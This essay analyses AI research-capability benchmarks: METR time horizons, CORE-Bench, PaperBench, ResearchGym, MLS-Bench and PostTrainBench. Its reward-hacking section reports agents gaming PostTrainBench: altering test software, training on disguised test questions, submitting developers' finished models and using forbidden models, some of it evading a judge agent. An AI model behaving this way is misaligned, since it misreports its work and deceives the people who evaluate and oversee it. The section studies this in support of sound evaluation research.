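In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart at about 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected to claims that the model had "broken" the graph, because the graph lacked hard enough tasks only when the standard was 50% success. The objection is fair. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least once, but only four of them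 reliably. The 80% horizon of Mythos Preview was about 4 hours, well within the range of METR's tasks, so the 80% series could continue for longer on the same suite. METR is less hopeful about the 99% horizon that some critics ask for, since measuring it would take many more tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result.

### Extrapolating to December 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach a median of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. The longest at the time was about five hours, for Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but she went higher because the trend might have sped up. On 5 March, after the Opus 4.6 result, she called her prediction much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would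 be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

The trend alone gives a wide range of answers. Over ten months (304 days), the horizon would grow by a factor of 2.9 if it doubled every 196 days (1.55 doublings), or by a factor of 5 if it doubled every 131 days (2.32 doublings). The table applies both rates to the central estimate for Opus 4.6 and to both ends of its interval.

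| Horizon in February | December, doubling every 196 days | December, doubling every 131 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 16 hours | 26 hours |
| 12 hours | 35 hours | 60 hours |
| 66 hours | 193 hours | 330 hours |

The results range from two working days to about two months of full-time work. Most of that spread comes from the starting point, which changes the results by a factor of 12, compared with 1.7 for the doubling time. A better measurement of Opus 4.6 would therefore improve a ten-month forecast more than settling whether progress has sped up.

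Extending the slower trend from the central estimate gives 35 hours, still inside Cotra's January range. The horizon would have to double about every 99 days to get from 12 hours to 100, which is faster than the trend since 2023 but slower than the 89-day trend since 2024, which would give 128 hours. Her new forecast is roughly in line with the most recent trend, although she did not rely on the curve alone. She also cited the long tasks that Opus 4.6 had solved, and agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), jobs that would take a person weeks or months. She acknowledged that those projects had unusually precise specifications.

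One indirect check favours the slower trend. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours in late 2026. If this is a 50% horizon, it is close to the 35 hours in the table and well below 100 hours. But Todd inferred it from Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number, by extending a relationship found among weaker models.

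Cotra also doubts that hours will mean much for tasks this long. METR tries to use tasks that people cannot simply split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems do not count as a thousand-hour task. A one-hour debugging job is hard to split this way, but a month-long software project usually isn't, because a team can divide it up. If an agent can reliably do 80-hour tasks, other agents might split a much larger project into pieces of that size, and the measured horizon could rise sharply without a matching gain in ability. Cotra expects such splitting to work only partly, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

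Cotra put the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2026 at 10%, and thought it much more likely in the next three to five years. The Opus 4.6 result lowered her confidence in the 10% estimate more than it changed the estimate, because she could no longer find a solid trend that ruled automation out.

METR published a larger update on 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, though models did worse on tasks that require judgment than on coding. This is some evidence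 against the idea that the earlier growth was an artefact of a suite with too few long tasks. However, the lengths of the new tasks are again estimates, so the doubt about the human times remains.

### Disputes about the tasks and the people

*Against the METR graph*, by Witkin, is the most thorough attack on the method. Witkin thinks the method provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. His first complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic, and METR's Kwa and colleagues themselves list ways the tasks differ from real work: a program scores every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely tight, single mistakes seldom ruin a run, and the environment changes only when the agent changes it. They also rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", and no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been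 the headline result.

Kwa and colleagues reply that models improved at a similar rate on the messier and the cleaner tasks. This answers the criticism as it applies to the slope, at least for models up to early 2025. But even the messier tasks were scored automatically, so the comparison doesn't show how fast AI is improving at work that a program can't score.

Witkin also suspects contamination. About a third of all HCAST tasks have public solutions, and of the 35 task families that Witkin could confirm were used in the time-horizon suite, 21 had public solutions or public task descriptions. In one small test that avoids this problem, METR asked agents to make a set of changes to its own private code. They succeeded about as often as the curve predicted from the time outside contractors needed. Memorized solutions could still have helped on some of the other tasks, but they are unlikely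 to explain the whole result.

His strongest objection concerns the people who supplied the human times. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks and got only about three successful attempts per HCAST task. It also paid them by the hour, which rewards slow work. Witkin reports that METR offered bonuses for succeeding and for being the fastest, which counter that incentive. For someone earning $75 an hour on a task that takes two hours on average, an extra hour brings in $75, while being the fastest brings in $150. But someone with no chance of being the fastest has little reason to hurry.

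These flaws matter less for the doubling time than for the horizons. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon is also twice as long, and the doubling time stays the same. The trend changes only if the error grows or shrinks with task length.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's method also ignores failed human attempts, which made up almost half of the attempts at tasks longer than a minute in the original study. Accounting for them raised the horizons by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether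 METR had given harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, the longest tasks would take a typical professional longer than METR estimated, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

Even with a perfect sample of contractors, a task's measured length would depend on whose hours are counted. METR says its times apply to someone with little context, such as a new hire, rather than an engineer who knows the project. On METR's private code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers.

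OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 report, estimates how often the company's agents succeed at real research tasks inside the company. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a logistic curve to each month's two figures gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling about every five months, which is between METR's two rates, though each curve rests on only two points and the mix of tasks may have changed. The October horizon is about one-sixteenth of Todd's 30 to 40 hours. METR found gaps this large between contractors and maintainers, so familiarity with the work could explain most of the difference.

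The gap at 80% success is harder to explain in the same way. Naam puts the 80% horizon for real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, a much larger gap than the one between contractors and maintainers. At OpenAI, success also falls slowly as tasks get longer, so agents still fail fairly often on short tasks and the 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. Naam adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict. A forecaster could therefore find fast or slow progress at the same company, depending on the success rate they chose.

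## Replicating papers on CORE-Bench and PaperBench

"Replicating a paper" can mean three jobs of very different difficulty. Rerunning means getting the paper's code to work with its data and checking that it produces the same results. Rebuilding means writing the code from scratch using only the paper's text. The third job is to start from the paper's problem without its solution and try to find a method that works at least as well.

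Clark cites the rise in CORE-Bench scores from 21.5% to 95.5% under a heading about implementing entire scientific papers. But CORE-Bench gives the agent a paper's code and tests whether the agent can rerun it. Much of the rise also came from changes to the scaffold and the grading.

### Rerunning a paper's code

Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) built the tasks in *CORE-Bench* from 90 papers in computer science, medicine and the social sciences. They selected the papers from 5,090 packages on CodeOcean, a website where researchers publish code and data in a form that other people can run. To qualify, a paper's code had to be in Python or R, run in under 45 minutes with a fairly simple command, and give nearly the same results every time.

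Each paper became three tasks. On the easy level, the agent gets the output of a successful run and only has to find the answers there. On the medium level, it gets a Dockerfile, a recipe that sets up the right software automatically. On the hard level, which Clark cites, it gets the code, the data and a README file, and must install the software and work out which command to run. The questions ask for specific results, such as a neural network's test accuracy after ten rounds of training. An agent passes a task only if it answers every question correctly. Siegel and colleagues ran each paper's code three times, and the grader accepts answers within the range where 95% of further runs should fall. They developed their agents on 45 of the papers and tested them on the other 45, so each test paper is worth 2.2 percentage points.

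The best result on CORE-Bench's hard level at launch was 21.5%, from GPT-4o in a scaffold called CORE-Agent. The same model scored 6.7% in AutoGPT, the general-purpose scaffold on which CORE-Agent is based. Siegel and colleagues tripled the score with a few days of work on the scaffold, adding a check on the format of the answer file and some hints, such as to install the necessary packages before running anything.

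Scores with CORE-Agent rose slowly over the next year. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists 35.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and only 26.7% for GPT-5, released in August. The highest score before December was 51.1%, by Claude Opus 4.1. Its successor, Opus 4.5, first scored 42.2%, but about a week later the benchmark's developers announced that the same model had reached 95%.

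### How 42% became 95%

The developers explained the change in a December 2025 post, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini had run Opus 4.5 in Claude Code instead of CORE-Agent, and it passed 35 of the 45 tasks. He also found mistakes in the grading. For some questions, the code gives the same number every time, so the three manual runs left no margin for error, and the grader rejected answers that differed by a tiny rounding error. Other questions were vague enough to have more than one valid answer. The developers checked the model's responses to eight affected tasks by hand and marked them all correct. They removed another task because its dataset was no longer online. These changes brought the score to 42 out of 44.

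The table divides the whole rise since 2024 into steps.

| Agent | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in CORE-Agent | 21.5% | – |
| Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent | 42.2% | +20.7 points |
| Opus 4.5 in Claude Code | 77.8% | +35.6 points |
| Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, with corrected grading | 95.5% | +17.7 points |

On this breakdown, better models account for 28% of the rise, the scaffold for 48% and the grading for 24%. The 28% also includes some changes other than the model. The 2024 version of CORE-Agent extended AutoGPT and stopped at $4 per task, while the 2025 version used a different software library, and Opus 4.1's record run cost about $9 per task.

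The shares also depend on the order of the steps. According to the leaderboard page *CORE-Bench Hard*, Opus 4.1 scored 51.1% in CORE-Agent and 42.2% in Claude Code. Starting from Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent, changing only the model or only the scaffold lowers the score by 8.9 points, while changing both raises it by 26.7. Each loss amounts to four papers and could be chance, but the gain clearly came from the combination, so it makes little sense to credit either part with a fixed share. The developers were unsure of the reason, but suggested that Anthropic might have tuned its newer models to work well in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, hindered stronger ones.

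The grading correction is different because it revealed correct answers that the program had missed. However, the leaderboard gives a corrected score only for Opus 4.5. Earlier agents may have lost points to the same mistakes, though probably fewer points. The developers say many of the errors appeared only when agents became good enough to solve tasks in unexpected ways.

Nadgir and colleagues read the agents' logs and found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20. A typical shortcut was a file left over from an earlier run that contained the answer, so an agent could pass without running anything. They fixed or removed these tasks and added ten new ones to make CORE-Bench v1.1, which has 39 tasks. The best agents still scored between 97% and 100%, so shortcuts do not explain the saturation.

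The new version also shows how unstable the effect of a scaffold is:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 89.7% (Claude Code) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92.3% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 51.3% | 94.9% (Codex CLI) |

For Opus 4.5, the gap between the two scaffolds shrank from 35.6 points on the original tasks to less than 8. The new tasks, the new grading and differences in the test set-up could all have contributed. The gap is very large for GPT-5.4, which may be because the model read its answers from images of plots more often in CORE-Agent. According to the logs, it did so in 56% of runs, compared with 1% in Codex CLI. Across the models, reading a plot worked well after the original code had run cleanly, but only about half the time when the agent had given up on that code.

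These results also cast doubt on the timing of the rise. GPT-5 scored 26.7% with CORE-Agent in 2025, but 84.6% on v1.1 with Codex CLI. The tasks are not identical, and Codex CLI had improved in the meantime. Still, GPT-5, released in August 2025, could probably rerun most of the papers months before the December announcement. The sudden jump in Clark's series partly reflects when somebody tried a better scaffold.

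### Outside the benchmark's papers

CORE-Bench takes its papers from CodeOcean, and these are easier to rerun than most. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) calls this selection bias a major limitation of the benchmark. Siegel and colleagues chose reproducible papers deliberately, since otherwise nobody could tell whether a failure was due to the agent or the code. But they also analysed a 2022 challenge in which volunteers could fully reproduce only 18 of 28 machine learning papers that came with code and data.

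Nadgir and colleagues ran two tests of whether the skill carries over. Twelve agents scored between 84% and 100% on 19 further tasks, mostly from engineering and physics. The last round of checks on these tasks covered only those that agents had got wrong, which tends to raise scores, but the result is still good evidence that the skill extends beyond the original fields.

The other test compared how long people took to replicate results with and without an agent. Five of the co-authors attempted results from 20 machine learning and social science papers, including papers that nobody had confirmed to be reproducible. They did some by hand and some with GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI. Working by hand took 2.11 times as long, and the real difference is probably larger, because five of the 25 manual sessions hit the three-hour limit and none of the agent sessions did. The agent finished 19 of its 25 sessions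 without help. The study did not check whether the final results were correct, and its participants had an interest in the outcome, but it suggests that agents save a good deal of time on ordinary papers too.

### Rebuilding a paper from its text

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 papers that were selected for a talk or a spotlight at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. The agent gets the paper and some clarifications from its authors, but may not look at their code. It has to write its own code and a script that runs all the experiments. The testers then run that script on a clean machine, which lets them tell real results from numbers that the agent typed in.

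A program cannot check this work with a few questions, so each paper has a rubric, which Starace and colleagues wrote with one of the paper's authors. The rubric is a tree. Its root represents the whole replication, the branches divide this into smaller and smaller parts, and each leaf is one requirement that an expert could check in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves between them. Some leaves ask whether the code for an experiment looks correct, others whether it ran, and others whether the result matches the paper. A leaf scores 1 or 0. Every higher point in the tree scores the weighted average of the *k* points directly below it:

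*S* = (*w*₁*S*₁ + … + *wₖSₖ*) / (*w*₁ + … + *wₖ*)

The weights reflect each part's importance, not its difficulty. Suppose a paper has a main contribution with weight 2 and a minor one with weight 1. The main contribution has one leaf of each kind, equally weighted. The agent's code looks right and runs but gives the wrong result, so this contribution scores 2/3. The minor contribution has a code leaf and a result leaf, also equally weighted, and the agent passes only the code leaf, so this contribution scores 1/2. The paper's score is then (2 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/2)/3, or 61%, although the agent has reproduced none of the results. Partial credit makes gradual progress visible, but it also makes 61% on PaperBench very different from 61% on CORE-Bench, where a paper counts only if every answer is right.

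Human experts need tens of hours to grade one attempt, so the language model o3-mini acts as the judge, for about $66 per attempt. On five partial replications that people had also graded, it had an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing and 1 for perfect grading. F1 combines two error rates, wrongly passing a rubric leaf and wrongly failing one. The judge got about one leaf in six wrong. Random mistakes largely cancel out over hundreds of leaves, but a judge that was consistently too generous would raise every score.

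Agents had 12 hours per paper. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best launch score with the basic scaffold, 21.0%, but the choice of scaffold again made a large difference. Starace and colleagues noticed that most models stopped early, either because they treated the task as finished or because they hit a problem they could not solve. A second scaffold, IterativeAgent, prevented them from stopping and prompted them to work in small steps, which reversed the order of the two best models.

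| Model | Basic scaffold | IterativeAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | 21.0% | 16.1% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |

For a human baseline, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were pursuing a PhD in machine learning. Three of them attempted each of four papers, working part-time, and after a week only the best of the three continued. On the three papers where that person worked for 48 hours, the average score was 41.4%, compared with 26.6% for o1. The model was ahead at first but hardly improved after the first hour, and people overtook it after about a day. The comparison somewhat favors the people, because it takes the best of three attempts and they could use AI assistants. But even they scored far below 100%, so an agent could match strong researchers on PaperBench with a seemingly mediocre score.

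Later PaperBench scores are hard to compare with these. A full run with o1 cost about $8,000 before grading, and several later tests use a smaller version. OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex each use a subset of ten papers. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) uses a small part of Code-Dev, a variant that grades only whether the code looks right without running it, and stops agents after an hour. In the same scaffold, o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full benchmark, so a forecaster who mixed the two could mistake the 19-point difference for progress. The two scores were only weakly correlated, at 0.48. Newer models may also have an advantage because the original code for almost all the papers is public and may be in their training data.

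PaperBench therefore gives a starting level for rebuilding papers, but results on its smaller versions do not establish a trend from that level. Clark gives no PaperBench score in his essay, and his replication figures cover only rerunning.

### Finding the method

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five papers from leading 2025 conferences and removed each paper's new method from its code. They left the data, the scoring program and the older methods used for comparison. The agent has to invent a method that beats the best of these older ones, which serves as the baseline. The five papers divide into 39 sub-tasks, usually different datasets or settings, and one or more of these are the main target.

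An agent based on GPT-5 made three attempts at each paper, with 12 hours and $10 for each. It beat the baseline in one of the 15 attempts and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. The successful attempt, on a method for explaining a model's predictions from time series, also exceeded the paper's own result overall. However, it did so on only one of two measures, scoring 0.589 against the paper's 0.463. On the other, it scored 0.525, below the baseline's 0.573.

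The same runs look much better when reported as a share of the original paper's score. By that measure, the agent's best attempts averaged 76%, and some exceeded 90%. But the older methods used as baselines already scored close to the new ones. In a task on learning new categories without forgetting old ones, the agent's best accuracy was 80.4%, which is more than 90% of the paper's 88.0% but below the 86.8% of the baseline code it started with.

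A lack of ideas was only part of the problem. In over 20 attempts at the forgetting task, agents always proposed variations on the same combination of known techniques. Yet when Garikaparthi and colleagues described the missing method's central idea to the agent, the results mostly stayed below the baseline. In one case the agent understood the idea and planned it correctly, but its code for generating extra training data never produced any. Working from such a hint is rather like replicating a paper from a very short description, and GPT-5 was not reliable at that either. This evidence is only suggestive, because there was only about one such attempt per paper. Garikaparthi and colleagues also tried Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.2-Codex in Codex, with more time and money, and saw similar problems, although Codex completed 63% of the sub-tasks.

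*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested invention on a larger scale, with 140 tasks from 12 areas of machine learning. The agent sees the full code of at least three human methods, including the strongest that the researchers could reproduce, and has to invent a new one. It may change only one component, such as the training objective. On tasks where it could enlarge the model, a size limit stops it from gaining points that way. The new method has to work in at least three settings, for example on different datasets.

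On each measure, the worst human method scores 0 and the best scores 50. On measures without a natural maximum, a new method scores 80 if it doubles the best human method's lead over the worst. A task's score is the geometric mean over its settings, so a method that fails completely in one setting scores 0 for the whole task. The strongest human methods average 42.6 rather than 50 because different methods win on different measures.

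Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to the human score with 36.0, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 34.9 and GPT-5.4 with 27.8. An agent could have equalled the human score by copying the best method it had been shown, so its attempts at something new usually did worse than copying would have. Results varied widely by area. Opus 4.6 beat the human methods in optimization (50.1 to 41.3) but fell far behind in trustworthy learning (27.6 to 45.6), which covers topics such as privacy and resistance to attacks. Lyu and colleagues allowed only three test runs per task, which is few for research. More attempts helped on simpler tasks, but the gains soon levelled off. Some of the search methods the team tried improved results in the settings the agent could see but worsened them in a hidden one.

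### From rerunning to the harder jobs

Several models have taken tests of both rerunning and invention. The CORE-Bench scores below are from v1.1, in each developer's own scaffold.

| Model | Rerunning papers | Inventing a method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.6% | beat the baseline in 1 of 15 ResearchGym attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3% | 36.0 on MLS-Bench (best human methods: 42.6) |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 97.4% | 27.8 on MLS-Bench (best human methods: 42.6) |

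A model can score nearly perfectly at rerunning papers and still do poorly at inventing new methods. Rerunning scores also fail to show which model is better at invention, since GPT-5.4 did slightly better than Opus 4.6 at rerunning papers but much worse at improving on their methods. One reason is that the benchmarks pose different obstacles. A large part of CORE-Bench is installing old software, while ResearchGym sets up the software in advance so that installation problems can't cause a failure.

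Rebuilding is closer to rerunning, because the agent has to get experiments to run in both. But rebuilding also requires the agent to turn a description into correct code, which CORE-Bench does not test. An agent that could not run existing code would be unlikely to succeed at either of the harder jobs, so progress on CORE-Bench removed one obstacle to them. That progress cannot show how quickly agents will overcome the remaining obstacles.

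The low scores on invention need as much scrutiny as the high scores on rerunning. The agents had small budgets and used models that developers have since replaced, and most ran in scaffolds built by the benchmarks' developers. Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench under similar conditions, a week before it scored 95%.

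## Fine-tuning on PostTrainBench

PostTrainBench tests a small version of what Clark forecasts, one AI system improving another. An agent receives a raw language model and has to improve its score on a given test. Clark's essay compares agents' scores of 25–28% with 51% for versions tuned by the models' own developers. The agents therefore reach about half of the human level, but the raw models already scored some of those points before any tuning, and the developers were doing a different job.

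### What the agent has to do

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. The resulting base model contains a lot of knowledge but answers questions unreliably. Asked for a capital city, it may continue with more quiz questions. Post-training turns it into a useful assistant, and Lambert (2026) lists three main methods in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, it learns from judgements about which of several answers is better. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it attempts problems that a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Developers usually do many rounds of post-training.

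*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent one base model and one target test at a time. It uses four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and seven tests, for 28 combinations. The agent has ten hours on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, with internet access and a script that runs the target test. It gets no starter code, training data or suggested settings. It may not train on the test questions or change the test script, and it may submit only a model it has tuned from the given base.

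In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B, a base model from Google, on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. It checked the clock and the chip, then ran the base model on 20 problems and got 0%. It searched the web for suitable data and wrote a supervised fine-tuning script that filtered out any example containing one of more than 70 function names from HumanEval. The first attempt used about 203,000 examples, and the command timed out after almost six hours with only 38% of the work done.

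With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, and this time the training finished. The test script then crashed because Gemma, which also handles images, needed a configuration file that the agent had not saved. The agent downloaded the file, and the model scored 28.7% on 150 problems. Another round of training, with 30,000 examples, raised the score to 37.3%, and the agent submitted the result. The run took 9 hours 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees.

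All the agents relied on supervised fine-tuning and spent their effort on the data and settings, often writing several versions of the same script. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage. Many agents stopped well before the ten-hour limit.

### The agents' share of the gain

The base models average 7.5% before any training, so an agent that did nothing would still score 7.5%. The fair measure of an agent's uplift is its gain as a share of the developers' gain:

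share = (agent's score − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5)

For scores of 25% and 28%, this gives 40% and 47%. Dividing the scores directly by 51% gives 49% and 55%, which credits the agents with points they did not earn.

These averages weight each target *i* in proportion to 1/(*dᵢ* − *bᵢ*), where *dᵢ* is the average score of the developers' versions and *bᵢ* is that of the base models. Targets on which the developers gained little count for more. For example, competition mathematics has a weight of 0.23, while function calling, where a model has to write a correct command for a piece of software, has a weight of 0.07. With this weighting, the overall share is the average of the seven targets' separate shares, each calculated by dividing the agent's gain on a target by the developers' gain on the same target.

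Part of the gain requires very little training. Rank and colleagues test every model with a fixed prompt format, and base models often fail because they answer in the wrong form. They score 8.5% on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test where guessing gives 25%. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt and dropped the chat formatting, the base models' average rose from 7.5% to 18.1%.

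Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in the paper, scored 23.2%, 5.1 points more than that. Function calling accounts for all of the difference, adding 5.5 points to the weighted average while the other six targets together subtract about half a point. In early 2026, the average mostly reflected success at one narrow skill and at getting models to answer in the right format, although Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page describes it as a measure of broad post-training competence.

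That had changed by autumn. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a November paper about a new scaffold for this kind of work, lists scores for newer agents on version 1.1 of the benchmark. The best general-purpose agent in its comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, beats the prompted base models on all seven targets.

| Target | Base models | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Developers' versions | GPT-5.6 Sol's share of the developers' gain |
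|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (function calling) | 1.5% | 75.9% | 94.4% | 85.0% | 111% |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 12.8% | 24.7% | 64.0% | 71.5% | 87% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5% | 25.5% | 30.1% | 36.2% | 78% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 20.4% | 41.0% | 69.5% | 87.0% | 74% |
| HealthBench, easy version (medical conversations) | 9.5% | 18.8% | 27.4% | 43.3% | 53% |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 1.3% | 7.8% | 26.4% | 70.2% | 36% |
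| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 29.2% | 21% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 23.2% | 36.2% | 51.1% | 66% |

Agents had already beaten the developers in a few individual cases. In the paper, GPT-5.1 Codex Max tuned Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Another agent got SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84% for Hugging Face's version, which was specifically trained to use tools. An agent also narrowly beat Google's version of Gemma on GPQA, 33% to 31%. GPT-5.6 Sol beats the developers on function calling even when scores are averaged over all four base models, but it is still far behind them in competition mathematics.

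### What the 51% measures

Clark wrote in *ImportAI 449* that agents can do this work, "but not as well as humans". But no human took the test, and according to PostTrainBench's website, the developers' models are not directly comparable with the agents'.

Two differences favour the agents. The developers made one version of each base model, which had to chat, reason, write code, handle several languages and refuse dangerous requests. An agent makes a separate model for each target, and nobody checks whether a model tuned for function calling can still do arithmetic. The agent can also run the target test as often as time allows and submit the version that scores best, so some of that version's lead will be luck with those particular questions.

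Developers have far more resources than the agents. Official post-training takes thousands of GPU hours, and expert teams can spend months on it. An agent's 28 runs use at most 280 GPU hours in total. The GPU time costs up to about $840, and model fees for Opus 4.6 add $600–750. Lambert argues that complete post-training at the frontier is quickly becoming less accessible because it needs so many resources. The gap between the benchmark and real post-training is therefore probably growing.

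These differences do not fully cancel out, because their importance varies by target. Function calling is a narrow skill with a strict format that a model can learn from fairly few examples, so specialising helps a lot. Competition mathematics needs long chains of correct reasoning, which developers usually train with a great deal of reinforcement learning, so a limit of ten hours on one chip is a serious handicap. Given the two sets of conditions, one would expect roughly the pattern of wins and losses in the table even if agents and engineers were equally skilled.

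A score of 51% would therefore not show that agents were as good as the developers' teams, and a score of 36% does not show that they are worse than a typical engineer. Comparing agents with engineers would require giving engineers the same base models, one H100 and ten hours. FrontierML comes closer to such a comparison because its human researcher worked on the benchmark's own tasks with a fixed budget.

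### Reward hacking

Reward hacking depends on a gap between what people want and what they measure. Rank and colleagues want a model that is better at writing Python, but they measure its score on a particular set of Python problems. Training the model on those problems raises the score without making the model much better at others. An agent trying to raise the score can find this shortcut, which is usually less work than making the model better at Python in general. Reinforcement learning can strengthen this tendency because it rewards whatever raised the score, including shortcuts that go unnoticed. The agents on PostTrainBench are told to get the highest score they can, and although they don't learn during the run, they bring whatever habits their own training gave them.

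In early trials with simpler instructions, an agent using Codex changed the testing software to inflate its scores, and a Claude agent downloaded a finished model instead of training one. Rank and colleagues then wrote explicit rules against such tricks and added a judge agent, based on GPT-5.1 Codex, that reads the code from each run. If the judge finds test data in the training set or a forbidden model, the run gets the base model's score.

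Cheating continued, although the agents generally acknowledged the rules. In one batch of newly tested agents, the judge flagged 23 runs by five different agents for training on test data. Opus 4.6 was responsible for 12 of these, out of 84 runs, or 14%. The methods ranged from crude to fairly careful:

- MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times, with a comment in the code explaining that this was to overfit.
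- Kimi K2.5 labelled copied HumanEval problems as synthetic examples.
- Opus 4.6 copied HumanEval problems and added a suffix to the function names, leaving the logic and the tests unchanged.
- Opus 4.6 also looked up which function-calling questions its model had failed and wrote training data aimed at exactly those.

Kimi K2.5 once gave up on training and submitted the developers' finished version of Qwen3-1.7B, stating the reason in its code. GPT-5.1 Codex Max broke a different rule, which forbade using OpenAI's models to write training data. About two and a half hours into the run, it noted the rule and chose another approach. After about four more hours of failed training, it used the forbidden models. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the agent's context window.

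Some cases look more like mistakes. The function-calling test questions are available online in a file labelled "train". GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to notice this, and the judge caught it using test data with three of the four base models. The 89% win over Google came from the same agent on the same test, so a single case that the judge missed could have produced it. A genuine win is more believable now that several newer agents average over 90% on function calling.

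The penalties also lower the scores of agents that get caught. Opus 4.6 was flagged 12 times, including eight times on HumanEval, where it had only 12 runs. If each flag was for a separate run, two-thirds of its HumanEval results were replaced with the base models' scores. That probably explains why it averaged 24.7% on HumanEval while the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 42.4%. Had Opus 4.6 matched Sonnet there, its overall score would have been about 25.1% instead of 23.2%. If a later model scores above 23.2%, part of the gain may come from cheating less or hiding it better.

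The judge can miss cheating or flag runs that didn't cheat. Cheating is easy to detect when an agent describes it in a comment, but much harder when the test problems are part of a larger public dataset, as happened with Opus 4.6. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. The best agent had the most flags, but the second-best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had none.

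Thinking Aides' *To Train or To Game* argues that the benchmark's design gives agents no reason to distinguish between improving the model and gaming the test, because the penalty comes only after the run. An experiment in *BAITBENCH* (2026) suggests that the written rules still make a difference. When the experimenters removed the four rules against specific cheats from the instructions, agents cheated in four out of five runs. Five runs are too few for a reliable rate, but the result is far above the 14% for Opus 4.6 with the rules in place.

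### Results through autumn 2026

The table gives the main results in order. The first three are from Rank and colleagues and the rest from *TrainExplorer*.

| Agent | Date | Score | Share of the developers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code | September 2025 (model release) | 9.9% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code | November 2025 (model release) | 17.1% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | February 2026 (added to leaderboard) | 23.2% | 36% |
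| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | April 2026 (added to leaderboard) | 28.6% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | by November 2026 | 32.9% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | by November 2026 | 36.2% | 66% |
| GLM-5.2 in TrainExplorer | November 2026 | 39.0% | 72% |

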